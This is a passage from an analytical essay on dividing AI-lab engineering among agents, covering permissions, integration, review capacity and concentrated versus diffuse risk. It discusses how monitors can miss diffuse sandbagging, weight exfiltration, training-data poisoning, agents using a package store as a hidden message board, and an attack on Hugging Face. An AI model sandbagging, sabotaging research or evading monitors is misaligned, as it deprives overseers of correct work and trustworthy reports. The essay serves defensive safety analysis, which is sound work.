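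| Find out why training runs crash | Logs, code, settings and perhaps hardware records | Starting and changing jobs | Which runs are most urgent |

The first three jobs fit premise 3 well, since their rows include neither the weights nor control of a real training run. The crash investigation does not fit unless the laboratory can reproduce the crash on an isolated machine. The agent can then have wide permissions on that machine, because it holds nothing worth stealing or damaging.

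For jobs in between, an agent can start with little and ask for more. It might request one log file and explain the need, and an engineer would approve or refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary uses the word *prescript* for this kind of rule, which lets a person judge the request before access is granted. If one job in five needs an extra file and the wait is half an hour, the average delay is only six minutes per job. The arrangement depends on the agent accepting a refusal, so the permissions must still block access if the agent tries to get around one.

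A record of these requests would also let a laboratory measure how far premise 3 holds for its own work. If only one kernel job in 50 needs more than its standard package, narrow context suits kernel work. If half of all debugging jobs need more, and engineers approve nearly every request without reading it, the agents have wide access in practice, and the laboratory should decide whether it trusts them with that access.

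## Putting the pieces back together

A laboratory that controls what each agent can see and change still has to combine the agents' finished work into one model. A new kernel, a repaired data loader and a learning rate from a sweep may each have passed their tests, but the next training run uses all three together. Premise 4 of the argument for splitting the work is that pieces that are safe on their own are also safe together. Premise 5 is that a trusted party, the integrator, can split and rejoin the work at an acceptable cost.

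### The integrator's three jobs

On a small project, one engineer may split the work, merge the results and accept the combined result in an afternoon, but each of these three jobs requires different access.

| Job | What the integrator decides | Affordances it needs | What a careless or ill-intentioned integrator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Which pieces there are, what each agent sees, and how to test each result | Reading the plans and most of the code, instructing agents, handing out permissions | Leave out a requirement, or set a test that bad work can pass |
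| Merging | How the results fit together | Writing to the shared code | Add a fault that none of the pieces contained |
| Accepting | Whether the result is good enough to use | Reading tests of the whole, approving its use in real training | Approve a faulty whole |

Whoever instructs an agent can use that agent's permissions, so splitting carries risk even though it produces only instructions and looks the safest of the three. An integrator that can't open the weights but can tell another agent to open them has nearly as much power as one with direct access. A laboratory can limit this power by writing a few standard packages of permissions, such as one file and one test machine for a kernel job, and letting the integrator choose only among those. Omissions are harder to guard against. If the integrator forgets a requirement, it will be missing from every agent's instructions, and no agent's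 test will reveal the gap.

Merging can create new faults even when no two agents have edited the same line. Suppose one agent changes the data loader so that it drops empty documents, and another writes code that restarts a crashed run from a saved document number. Each change works alone, but together they restart the run in the wrong place if the saved number includes empty documents and the new loader doesn't count them. When two agents have edited the same line, the integrator has to write a version that neither of them has tested.

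Accepting the combined work requires the least access, since the integrator only has to read test results and answer yes or no. But this decision affects the most, because it determines what goes into the next model.

### Two correct parts and a wrong average

A bug that engineers fixed in October 2024 shows how components that are each correct can produce a wrong result when combined. It involved gradient accumulation, a way of training on batches too large for a GPU's memory. The training program splits the batch into smaller pieces, computes a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights) for each piece, adds the gradients up, and then adjusts the weights once. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

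A user, Benjamin Marie, noticed that the loss was higher with gradient accumulation than without it. *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by Unsloth, which makes software for training language models, gives the history. Another researcher had found the problem in 2021, but widely used training programs still had it three years later.

The error was in an average. Suppose a batch has two pieces, one with 10 tokens and a mean loss of 4, the other with 90 tokens and a mean loss of 2. The true mean is

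(10 × 4 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 2.2

The faulty programs took the mean of each piece and then averaged the two means:

(4 + 2) / 2 = 3.0

| | Tokens | Mean loss | Correct share of the result | Share in the faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short piece | 10 | 4 | 10% | 50% |
| Long piece | 90 | 2 | 90% | 50% |

Each token in the short piece therefore counted nine times as much as each token in the long one. The model was learning too much from short texts and too little from long ones.

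Both parts of the program matched their descriptions. The loss function returned the correct mean for the tokens it received, and the accumulation code averaged those means correctly. The average of the means equals the overall mean when every piece has the same number of tokens, so a test with texts of equal length would also have passed.

Unsloth traced the gap between the loss curves to the division by the number of tokens. When it removed that division, the curves for all its ways of splitting the batch coincided. Many people had blamed rounding, but the gap remained when researchers used a more precise number format.

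Unsloth's runs always showed a higher loss with gradient accumulation, and its post proves this for a small case. The proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, which gives short texts a higher loss per token than long ones. If short texts had a lower loss per token, the faulty average would be too low. An engineer therefore couldn't correct old results by subtracting a fixed amount.

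Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes the repair to Transformers, the company's library for training models. The new loss function adds up the losses and divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch. The function receives only one piece of the batch at a time, so another part of the program has to supply that number. The problem came partly from this narrow context, and the repair consisted largely of passing one more number between the two parts.

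The same mistake is still easy to make. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a custom loss function has to include the token count, or the training program divides by the number of accumulation steps. An agent given only a description of the loss could write a good function and still reintroduce the mistake.

Unsloth points out that large training runs were also exposed, because accumulation is common in training on many GPUs. In its tests, the fix brought the final weights more than ten times closer to those from full-batch training. The practical damage is unknown because neither company measured how much worse the affected models were at anything users cared about.

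The most useful check compared whole runs. Unsloth kept the total batch at 16 texts, processed them 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 at a time, and looked for differences. An integrator can often make a similar comparison between a complicated setup and a simpler one that should give the same answer. This takes little effort, but someone has to think of it, and nobody working on only the loss function or only the accumulation code would have had a reason to.

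### Systems that leak once someone connects them

Computer security has a similar problem with secrets. Military computers have long served both users cleared to read secret files and users who are not. Such a system is secure if users without clearance can learn nothing about the secrets from what the computer shows them. In the 1980s, researchers hoped to build large secure systems by connecting small ones they had already proved secure.

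The textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* gives a simple example of how this can fail. A device combines two secret inputs with a random string of bits, called a pad. It sends the result to a public output and a copy of the pad to a secret output. It combines strings by comparing them bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, so combining anything with the same string twice restores the original.

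Suppose the first secret input is 1011, the second is 0000 and the pad is 0110. The public output is 1101. This reveals nothing, because the pad is random and every other output was equally likely. Now someone connects the secret output to the second secret input, so that the pad goes into the calculation twice and cancels itself out:

| | First input | Second input | Pad | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
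| Device alone | 1011 | 0000 | 0110 | 1101 |
| Device with the loop | 1011 | 0110 | 0110 | 1011 |

The public output now equals the secret. The loop could run through a second device that only copies its secret input to a secret output. That device is also secure, because it has no public output. Connecting two secure systems can therefore cause a leak, even when the engineer sends secret data only to places that are allowed to hold it.

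Daryl McCullough drew the field's attention to this problem in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987). He found that two systems could each meet a common definition of security but no longer meet it once connected. He proposed a stricter definition, which he called restrictiveness because it restricts what a user can infer about secret data. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), he argued that systems that meet this definition remain secure however engineers connect them.

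Later researchers worked out when weaker definitions are enough. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, the requirement that secret activity must not affect what uncleared users see, survives composition as long as there is no feedback. They also gave a method for connecting systems with feedback. Mantel's *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (2002) unified many such results under one lemma and showed that some properties survive any connection, while others survive only restricted ones, such as a chain in which information travels one way. If no component that handles secrets is connected to one that serves the public, the arrangement itself gives the whole system most of the desired properties, without a separate proof for each part.

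Mantel also explains why ordinary theories of composition don't cover secrecy. An engineer can often see from one run that a program has given a wrong answer, but to see whether it leaks a secret, she has to know what it could have done on other runs. The output 1101 is harmless only because a different pad would have produced a different output from the same secret.

For an AI laboratory, the main lesson is to control the connections between subtasks as well as the subtasks themselves. Agents that hand their work to an integrator and receive nothing back are in the favourable one-way arrangement. But engineering depends on feedback. An agent learns which tests its code failed, reads what others have merged, and tries again. Some of that feedback can reveal information the laboratory meant to withhold, such as the answers to a test.

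The textbook's *cascade problem* is easier to look for. Under old American rules, one type of computer could handle unclassified and secret files, or secret and top-secret files, but never unclassified and top-secret files together. Connecting two approved machines, one of each kind, at the secret level created a system that held both unclassified and top-secret files. In a laboratory, one agent might have permission to read training data and write to a results folder, while another can read that folder and use the internet. Each agent's permissions could be reasonable on their own, but together they open a path from the training data to the internet. A program can trace such paths from a list of who can read and write what, but it can't trace a channel that nobody has listed, like the package store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

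These theorems also cover only secrecy. No comparable theorem guarantees that a model will be safe if every change to its training code was safe. The language models inside the agents are too complicated for proofs of this kind, so a laboratory would have to prove properties of the containers and connections around them.

### A hazard analysis of a typical laboratory

Other industries have methods for finding accidents in which no part breaks. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three of them to coding agents inside an AI company. The team, which included researchers from Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI, asked how such a company could become unable to audit, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. The methods ask different questions:

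- STECA examines a plan for running a system, and looks for duties that nobody has.
- STPA examines each command, such as stopping an agent, and asks how it could come too late, wrongly or not at all.
- FRAM examines ordinary variation in people's work, and asks how it could add up to an accident although nobody has failed.

No laboratory publishes a full plan for running its agents, so the team wrote one for an imaginary company. The plan drew on the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, their reports on particular models, and laws in California and the European Union. The company had ordinary safeguards, including monitors, sandboxes and human review of code.

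The documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, automatic security tests and sandboxes in some detail, but they don't identify who writes or updates the rules for each. Code review is the only later check, and reviewers judge single changes, not their cumulative effect on the rules. Suppose that every week a team adds one command to the list that agents can run without approval, and a reviewer reasonably accepts each addition. After a year the list has 52 new commands, with 1,326 possible pairs, and nobody has considered what an agent could do by combining them.

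The analysis also shows that much depends on merging, the only step in the team's model that has to combine four separate sources in one yes-or-no decision: the developer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules, and the monitor's risk score. The score may arrive after the decision. OpenAI's monitor took about 30 minutes, and the monitors in Anthropic's published descriptions also read finished sessions. Anthropic has since described a monitor that examines every action before it takes effect, so this part of the study is somewhat out of date.

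Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways in which such a company could become less safe through normal use. The rules for agents, reviewers and monitors might loosen together, because the same pressure to work faster affects them all. A new model might arrive before anyone has adjusted the monitors to it. Agents' code might gradually fill the codebase until the tests and documentation reflect the agents' habits. And a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with the code tends to confirm what the agent says it did. Showing the reviewer the code first is an easy partial remedy for this last problem.

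The study is best read as a list of things for laboratories to check. It did not confirm that any of the four patterns occurs in a real laboratory. Safety engineers normally use FRAM to observe people at work, but this team had only descriptions of how work should proceed. A duty with no publicly named owner may have one inside the company. Some of the hazards came from language models, the team did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity, and other analysts might have found different ones. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so the four patterns don't cover an agent that deliberately adapts to its monitors.

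Some of those checks need only simple records. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions to the rules, the delay between an alarm and a response, and the number of changes per reviewer. They would give the full figures to an auditor in confidence, since a public list of weak spots would also help attackers.

### How much people can check

A laboratory has to choose who combines the completed subtasks. If people do it, their speed limits the pace of the work. If an AI does it, it can read most of the code, instruct the other agents, write to the shared codebase and decide what enters a training run. It then has the high-trust affordances that splitting the work was supposed to keep from any single agent.

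Amdahl's law gives the cost of relying on people. Suppose people keep 20% of the work, agents do the rest 50 times as fast, and joining the pieces adds no further overhead. The project goes

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/50) ≈ 4.6

times as fast. Doubling the agents' speed would raise the gain only to 4.8. Reducing the human share makes a much larger difference:

| Share of the work left to people | Gain if agents are 50 times as fast | Limit if agents take no time at all |
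|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 5% | 14.5 | 20 |
| 1% | 33.6 | 100 |

A gain of 4.6 is still very large, and many companies would be happy with it. But a laboratory would quickly fall behind a competitor that leaves only 5% of the work to people, so laboratories are under strong pressure to move down the table.

The calculation also assumes that agents don't create more work for people, but review grows with the amount of code. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research on large organisations in which developers spent 10 to 15% of their working hours reviewing colleagues' code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. If review time grows in proportion to output, a fourfold increase would bring it to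 between 40 and 60% of working hours, and the eightfold increase in merged code that Anthropic reported for the second quarter would bring it to between 80 and 120%.

These figures are rough, because engineers can skim simple changes and line counts overstate how much useful work there is to check. Still, if engineers spent no more time on review than before, they could read only one line in eight with the same care. Either code would wait longer for review, or engineers would review it less carefully.

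Anthropic's response is an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change before it can merge. When the company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its website for users, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before release. That is a real improvement, because these bugs had got past the company's earlier checks, though the reviewer would have missed the rest. Because the test started from bugs that had caused noticeable trouble on a website, we can learn little from it about silent faults in training code or how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

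According to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic has said that the AI review mainly helps with infrastructure code, because researchers merge their code into the main codebase less consistently. Some experiment code may therefore get less review than code that runs servers, even though the experiments' results can decide how the company trains its next model.

People see even less of what the agents do while they work. By Mint's figures, about 50 transcripts reach people at Anthropic each week, one in 2,000 of those that its second monitoring system flags. If each takes half an hour, one person could examine all 50 in 25 hours, but examining every flagged transcript would take 50,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 1,250 people. Software therefore has to choose the cases, and if it ranks a serious one below the top 50 or so, no person will see it.

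### Agents as reviewers

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, thinks laboratories and other software companies should stop requiring human review of routine changes. He argues that people were never very good at it. One study at Microsoft concluded that review rarely finds deep errors in a program's logic, and another found that most comments were about style, small improvements and what the author meant. An agent can read the whole file, its history and all the tests, then repair a fault and run the tests again.

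Monperrus adds that human review of agents' code gives false assurance. The code looks tidy, the tests pass, and checking it properly would take hours, so the reviewer approves it. He would have independent agents check the code, and involve people when an agent is unsure or a change is risky.

Monperrus's argument about the queue and tired reviewers is persuasive, but he presents no new experiment. Much of his evidence for agents' ability comes from benchmarks in which they repair bugs that have already been reported, which is a different skill from finding unreported ones. He concedes that agents can silently approve what they don't understand, and that a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code if both come from the same model family. He suggests using several different models and training them to admit uncertainty.

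His exception for risky changes would also cover a lot of machine-learning research engineering. Editing three lines of a data loader can change what the next model learns. Under his rule, a person would still have to approve many changes to training code, and there would have to be a reliable way to identify them.

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a woman with no formal training in programming who relied on agents for most of the review. She operated a healthcare practice's software, which Claude agents built over six months to handle scheduling, payroll and notes. Fresh agents reviewed each change and sometimes audited the whole system. She approved the plans, tried new features in a private copy, and decided what to release. The agents had no access to patients' data.

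The software went into real use, which supports Monperrus to some extent, but several of the checks were faulty. Backup monitors confirmed that certain steps had taken place, but not that anyone could restore the data. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 planned checks didn't run and 76 of the other 80 passed, that report would show a 95% pass rate, although only 76% of the planned checks had passed.

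In the most damaging case, a monitor mistook a long-running job for a failed one and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work. If the monitor had been allowed only to raise an alarm, and not to attempt repairs, its mistake would have been only a nuisance.

The operator learned to test her checks by having agents recreate a known fault and making sure the relevant check failed. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with four public security references that nobody had consulted when writing them, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. They add that this doesn't show the system was secure. It also doesn't show that the models could work out such checks on their own, because they may have seen the public standards in training.

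Ferris and Bonilla studied only one operator and one system, so their case can't show how common such failures are. They also had no comparison group to show whether the reviewing agents reduced the number of defects. The operator helped design the process she was describing, though the researchers checked her account against project records where they could. The case is most useful for its examples of checks that fail while appearing to succeed. A laboratory with thousands of automated checks could have the same problem on a much larger scale.

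### Dividing the integrator's powers

The operator in the case study left nearly all the coding to agents but kept the decisions that were hard to undo. A laboratory can go further and give the integrator's three jobs to different parties. One AI could propose how to split the work, choosing from the standard packages of permissions. Another could merge the results in a copy of the codebase. A short, human-written program would update the real codebase only after the required tests and approvals. Neither AI could then change the shared code alone, although both might make the same mistake if they were copies of the same model.

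People could also spend their time on fewer, more important decisions. Suppose agents propose 400 changes a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all takes about 67 hours. Suppose also that 20 of them affect training data, permissions or the tests. A person could spend an hour on each of these 20 and four hours examining the merged result, which is 24 hours in total. A fixed rule should select the 20, for instance by which files a change touches, because an agent that classified its own changes could avoid review.

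An engineer should spend part of the four hours on comparisons over a longer period. She can compare the current list of permissions with the list from three months ago to see the combined effect of changes that looked reasonable one at a time. She can also compare the merged code with the last version she accepted, using the kind of trial run that suits a new kernel.

Both kinds of check are needed. If a rule had required a person to review all changes in training code, the reviewer would have seen the loss function behind the 2024 error. She would probably have approved it, because it calculated the mean correctly. Comparing a run that used accumulation with one that didn't would have shown her that something was wrong.

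## Harm from one action and harm that builds up

If someone proposes to give every agent on the cluster access to the model's weights, a careful reviewer can prevent the harm by refusing that one change. She can do much less about 1,000 changes that each make the next model very slightly worse, because no single one gives her a good reason to refuse it.

*Concentrated risk* is the risk that one or a few actions cause serious harm. *Diffuse risk* is the risk that serious harm builds up from many actions, none of which matters much alone. They differ in the number of actions involved, not in how bad the outcome is or whether anyone intended it. A plumber with the master key can empty a safe in one visit. He can also waste as much money over ten years by leaving every tap in the building dripping slightly, with each drip too minor for a tenant to report.

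A laboratory that looks only for the worst single action will miss harm that builds up over many small ones. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, study how to choose a chain of agents for a job, and measure the chain's risk by the largest loss at any step. This suits violations of safety or privacy, where a single violation can be unacceptable. They note that earlier work usually adds up the losses, which suits costs. Suppose a project has 1,000 jobs, and one does 100 units of damage while the rest do none. In a second project, each of 1,000 jobs does 0.1 units. The total is 100 in both, but the largest single loss is 100 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

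### When no single decision matters much

Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, described a setting with only diffuse risk in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. A low-stakes situation requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

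Christiano thought this setting was easier to make safe because developers can train the system on the decisions that come up and don't have to anticipate every dangerous situation. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases corrects it before the mistakes add up to much harm. But retraining would come too late if the system's first mistake in an unfamiliar situation were to send its weights to an outsider.

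He also states the goal as a formula. Over T decisions, the system should lose no more than about

ρ × k × √T

compared with a system that always acts as its developers would want. Here ρ is the most that one decision can cost, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can train the system on what has happened. Leaving out a constant, if ρ is 1 and k is 10, the limit is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it is 10,000, or only 0.01 per decision. The limit is useful only if ρk, the total damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

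The standard proof that training can meet this limit covers only convex problems, in which the error has a simple bowl shape. Christiano doesn't prove it for neural networks, but argues informally that training them would do about as well in practice. He also sets aside how to score decisions correctly, which he considers the main difficulty. A laboratory can measure a kernel's speed in milliseconds, but it has no comparable way to measure whether an agent's safety research was as good as the agent could have made it.

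He warns that a low-stakes world can still go badly wrong. Even if safeguards made every large change slow, things could "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. Diffuse risks can therefore be serious even when conditions make an AI system easier to train.

### Sorting the laboratory's tasks

The same distinction applies to four common jobs and to two affordances that agents often get along with a job.

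| Job or affordance | Likely kind of risk | Reach | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel for the main training run | Both: one approval lets it in, and its errors can add up over many steps | Every model trained with it | A long trial run on realistic data |
| Data-loader repair | Concentrated if it can add chosen documents, diffuse if it slightly distorts the data | Every model trained on what it delivers | Checksums for approved documents, and an independent program to check tokens and labels |
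| Hyperparameter sweep | Diffuse for routine settings, concentrated if it decides a major run or a safety measure | Every decision that relies on the result | Reruns with fresh seeds, by someone other than the agent |
| Evaluation code | Mostly concentrated, because one false score can lead to a release | Every model that the code tests | Running the test on models with known faults |
| Cluster permissions | Concentrated | Every job and machine they cover | Permission for one action on an isolated copy |
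| Access to weights | Concentrated | Everyone who could obtain a copy | No access, and no route from the weights to the internet |

The kernel is hard to classify because an agent submits the code once but the code runs an enormous number of times, and either the submission or each run could count as the action. The engineer who decides whether to accept the code faces the risk in a single decision, so she can justify an expensive trial first. But for someone looking for a fault in the kernel's output, the harm is spread across many rounding errors, each within the tolerance.

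Access can also let an agent do in one action harm that would otherwise take many. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers whether Claude could poison the training data of its successors. Anthropic thinks that giving a successor harmful goals would take much more data than Claude could write in one session. An agent that writes training documents would therefore have to misbehave many times, while one that can edit the data loader might add a whole collection of documents with a single change.

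Small changes can also make a single dangerous action possible, as with the growing list of commands that agents can run without approval. Twenty repairs that each make a safety test slightly more lenient could together let a dangerous model pass. The laboratory would then cause the harm through a single decision to release the model.

### What splitting removes and what it leaves

Splitting the work reduces the risk of harm from one action because fewer agents have the access needed to cause it. Suppose an agent with access to the weights leaks them in one session out of 100,000. If all 1,000 sessions on a project have access, the chance of a leak is about 1%. If the laboratory splits the project so that only 20 sessions need access, the chance falls to 0.02%. If humans do those 20 jobs instead, the agents can't leak the weights as long as the barriers around the other 980 sessions hold.

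Splitting doesn't reduce diffuse risk in the same way, because the same model still does the same share of the work. If a model's analyses miss one problem in 50, the laboratory will get about as many flawed analyses from 1,000 agents with one piece each as from one agent that does everything.

Christiano's formula multiplies ρ, the possible harm from one decision, by k, the number of decisions made before a laboratory discovers a fault. Suppose the laboratory cuts every task into ten pieces that each matter a tenth as much. Then ρ falls to a tenth, but if discovering a fault still takes a month, agents finish ten times as many pieces in that time, so k rises tenfold and ρk stays the same. The laboratory can lower ρk by withholding affordances, which reduces the damage that all the pieces together can do, or by finding faults sooner.

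Splitting the work can expose faults sooner, because a small piece with its own test is easier to check than a large project. It can also hide the work's purpose from the agent doing it. An agent that would sabotage safety research can't single it out if a kernel for a safety experiment looks like any other kernel. This works best on generic engineering, since an agent repairing a test for deception can usually tell what it is working on.

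Tests on individual pieces can also miss diffuse harm. If a laboratory accepts any piece that runs no more than 5% slower than expected, every piece can pass while running 4% too slow. The whole project is then 4% too slow, and only a test of the whole project will show it.

### A thousand pieces from one model

How faults add up depends on whether they occur independently. Suppose a laboratory divides a project into 1,000 pieces, and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one is

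1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Now suppose one blind spot in the model causes every fault. The project has a 0.1% chance of triggering it, and if it does, all 1,000 pieces fail together.

| | Independent faults | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faults per project | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one fault | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more faults | About 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
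| Number of faults if the blind spot matters | Does not apply | 1,000 |

Whether shared or independent faults are worse depends on the kind of harm. If a single fault would be a disaster, such as a leak of the weights, the shared blind spot is far less dangerous because it almost never causes any fault. If the harm is diffuse, so that the project can survive a few faults but not hundreds, independent faults are safer because a shared cause makes hundreds of faults much more likely.

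Real projects will be somewhere between these extremes. Copies of one model can behave very similarly, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but their instructions and data differ. That attack happened during a hacking test, so we can't use it to estimate how often copies make the same mistakes in ordinary engineering.

A laboratory can limit the chance that any fault occurs without knowing how closely the faults are linked. Shabadi and Alur use the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one fault can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. To keep the total at or below 1% for 1,000 pieces, the laboratory could require each piece to have at most a one in 100,000 chance of a fault. Testing a few hundred pieces couldn't confirm a rate that low. The bound also doesn't show how many faults will occur together.

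Shabadi and Alur's proof that their method is nearly optimal assumes that the losses are independent. They consider this assumption reasonable because safety often depends on how an agent behaves rather than whether it completes the task. This argument is less convincing for copies of one language model, because a single flaw could affect them all. The method still worked in experiments where the losses were somewhat correlated, but those experiments used agents trained to navigate and gather resources in simple simulated worlds.

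Using several models limits how much work one blind spot can spoil. If five models do 200 pieces each and have separate blind spots, the chance that at least one blind spot matters rises to about 0.5%, but each one spoils only 200 pieces. The models need to have different blind spots, and models trained on similar data may share them.

Shared faults are also easier to find by sampling. An engineer who closely examines 20 of the 1,000 pieces has only a 2% chance of picking a single faulty one, but if all the pieces have the same fault, any of the 20 can reveal it. A copy of the model that wrote the pieces may overlook the fault in all 20, so a person or a different model should examine the sample.

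### Deliberately mediocre work

In its February report, Anthropic assessed eight ways that Claude might help cause a catastrophe. It rated each by how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single action would be (complexity). These ratings nearly match the distinction between diffuse and concentrated risk.

| Possible misbehaviour | Frequency | Complexity | How much monitoring helps, according to Anthropic |
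|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | Weakly |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderately |
| Poisoning future training data | Moderate | Moderate | Moderately |
| Copying weights to an outside computer and running there | Low | High | Moderately |
| Running an unmonitored copy inside the company | Moderate | High | Weakly |

*Sandbagging* means deliberately doing worse than one can. An agent might write buggy or slow code, spend too long on an experiment, pursue unpromising ideas or give the wrong reason for a failure. Each of these acts is easy, but to do catastrophic harm the agent would have to repeat them very often without its performance dropping enough to prompt an investigation. Targeted sabotage takes fewer but better-chosen acts, such as tampering with a few important experiments so that they give the opposite result.

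Repetition usually makes misbehaviour easier to catch. If monitors have only a 2% chance of noticing each attempt, they have a 98% chance of noticing at least one of 200 independent attempts. Anthropic thinks catching even a small share of targeted sabotage would probably prevent a catastrophe, because it would then look for the rest and repair most of the damage.

This reasoning is much weaker for sandbagging, because one bad piece of code looks like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic adds that if the opportunity were obvious enough, a model might sandbag without writing any thoughts about it, leaving nothing incriminating for a monitor to read. The company is also not confident that it could detect the effect by comparing results across research fields, since some fields are harder than others.

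Anthropic relies mainly on its finding that Claude is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to sandbag often. It lists people's involvement in safety research only as a weak safeguard. In February, it thought sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a specific experiment or safeguard, but quadrupling would still turn two weeks of work into eight. Anthropic also expected people's involvement to become a weaker safeguard as agents did more on their own, and by its own index, the share of the work that Claude leads has risen sharply since then.

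Diffuse sandbagging remained a separate category in Anthropic's next report, in April, and in the August report, which covers events up to 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* (2026), a blog post about the August report, describes a further division into reversible and irreversible threats. For most reversible threats, Anthropic argues that a model would make several attempts, many of them where the company has monitors, and that the company would probably notice at least one and could then limit the harm. Anthropic excludes diffuse sandbagging from this argument and argues separately that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and might be caught.

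The company's wider case depends heavily on the claim that its models can't misbehave skilfully without leaving evidence. If so, the lack of evidence is reassuring, but less so for sandbagging, which leaves the least evidence, than for an attempt to steal weights. The blog post also reports that the Hugging Face attack made Anthropic less confident that severe misbehaviour would be obvious. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August report downgraded the safety verdict Anthropic had given itself in February. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the new report but had not.

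A laboratory could look for sandbagging by giving a random sample of the same jobs to a person or another model and comparing the results. Detecting small differences takes many comparisons. If job times have a standard deviation of half the average, the laboratory would need about 800 jobs in each group for a 5% difference in average time to equal two standard errors, but only about 22 for a 30% difference. It can therefore detect serious sandbagging fairly easily, while a persistent small loss of effort could go unnoticed for months.

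### Good work that adds up

Harm can also build up when every agent is honest and every piece of work is good. If 70 changes each speed up AI development by 1%, and the gains multiply, development becomes twice as fast:

1.01^70 ≈ 2.0

No reviewer would reject a correct kernel because it saves 1%. The five tests for a low-trust subtask wouldn't rule it out either, because they all concern what happens if the work is bad. More trustworthy agents wouldn't prevent the harm that builds up from such work, because they would do it just as well or better.

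People disagree about whether faster development would be harmful. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers, forecasters and policy experts. The two main dangers participants saw in automating AI research were that people would understand and control less of the process and that they would have less time to respond to what it produced. Some expected rapid progress towards very advanced systems, while others expected progress to slow much earlier. But they broadly agreed that extreme acceleration is possible and that governments and companies should prepare for it.

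Faster research would also bring the benefits of AI sooner and might produce better defences. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think the overall effect could go either way, depending partly on whether safety research speeds up as much as work on more powerful models. They suspect it may not, because safety is harder to measure. Splitting the work could make this imbalance worse. Work on kernels and training speed has clear tests, so a laboratory can give it to agents as bounded subtasks, while much of safety research would have to wait until people could do it.

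Chan and colleagues describe the danger as an *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow the gap, since agents leave detailed records and free researchers to spend more time checking. It can also widen the gap if agents produce more than people can review, or if researchers lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Faster progress could also raise the stakes of individual decisions. If many harmless pieces of work together made each new model a much larger advance than today's, the decision to train the next one would carry more risk.

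In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low because Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to automate the work fully. In May, METR rejected that inference in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It argued that development could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction. A laboratory that split the work successfully would come close to this arrangement, with agents doing the bounded pieces and people choosing the goals and accepting the results.

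METR also found serious weaknesses in the evidence. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In a crucial question, it asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five people at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One never directly answered the question, but METR found that Anthropic had counted this person as a no.

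METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Its criticism therefore concerns how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though METR reports that Anthropic made no redactions.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, by August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR's later figure of 1.9 times is only weak confirmation, because it measures the rise in benchmark scores. Still, both figures suggest that a laboratory can speed up a great deal while people still direct the work.

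### Measuring the build-up

A laboratory can't see diffuse harm or acceleration by approving changes one at a time, so it needs measures of their total effect. Chan and colleagues propose 14 such measures, several of which are relevant to the risks of splitting the work. They also estimate how hard it would be for companies to collect some of them.

| What to measure | What it would help to reveal | Effort for a company |
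|---|---|---|
| Which permissions AI systems have | Concentrated risk | Fairly low |
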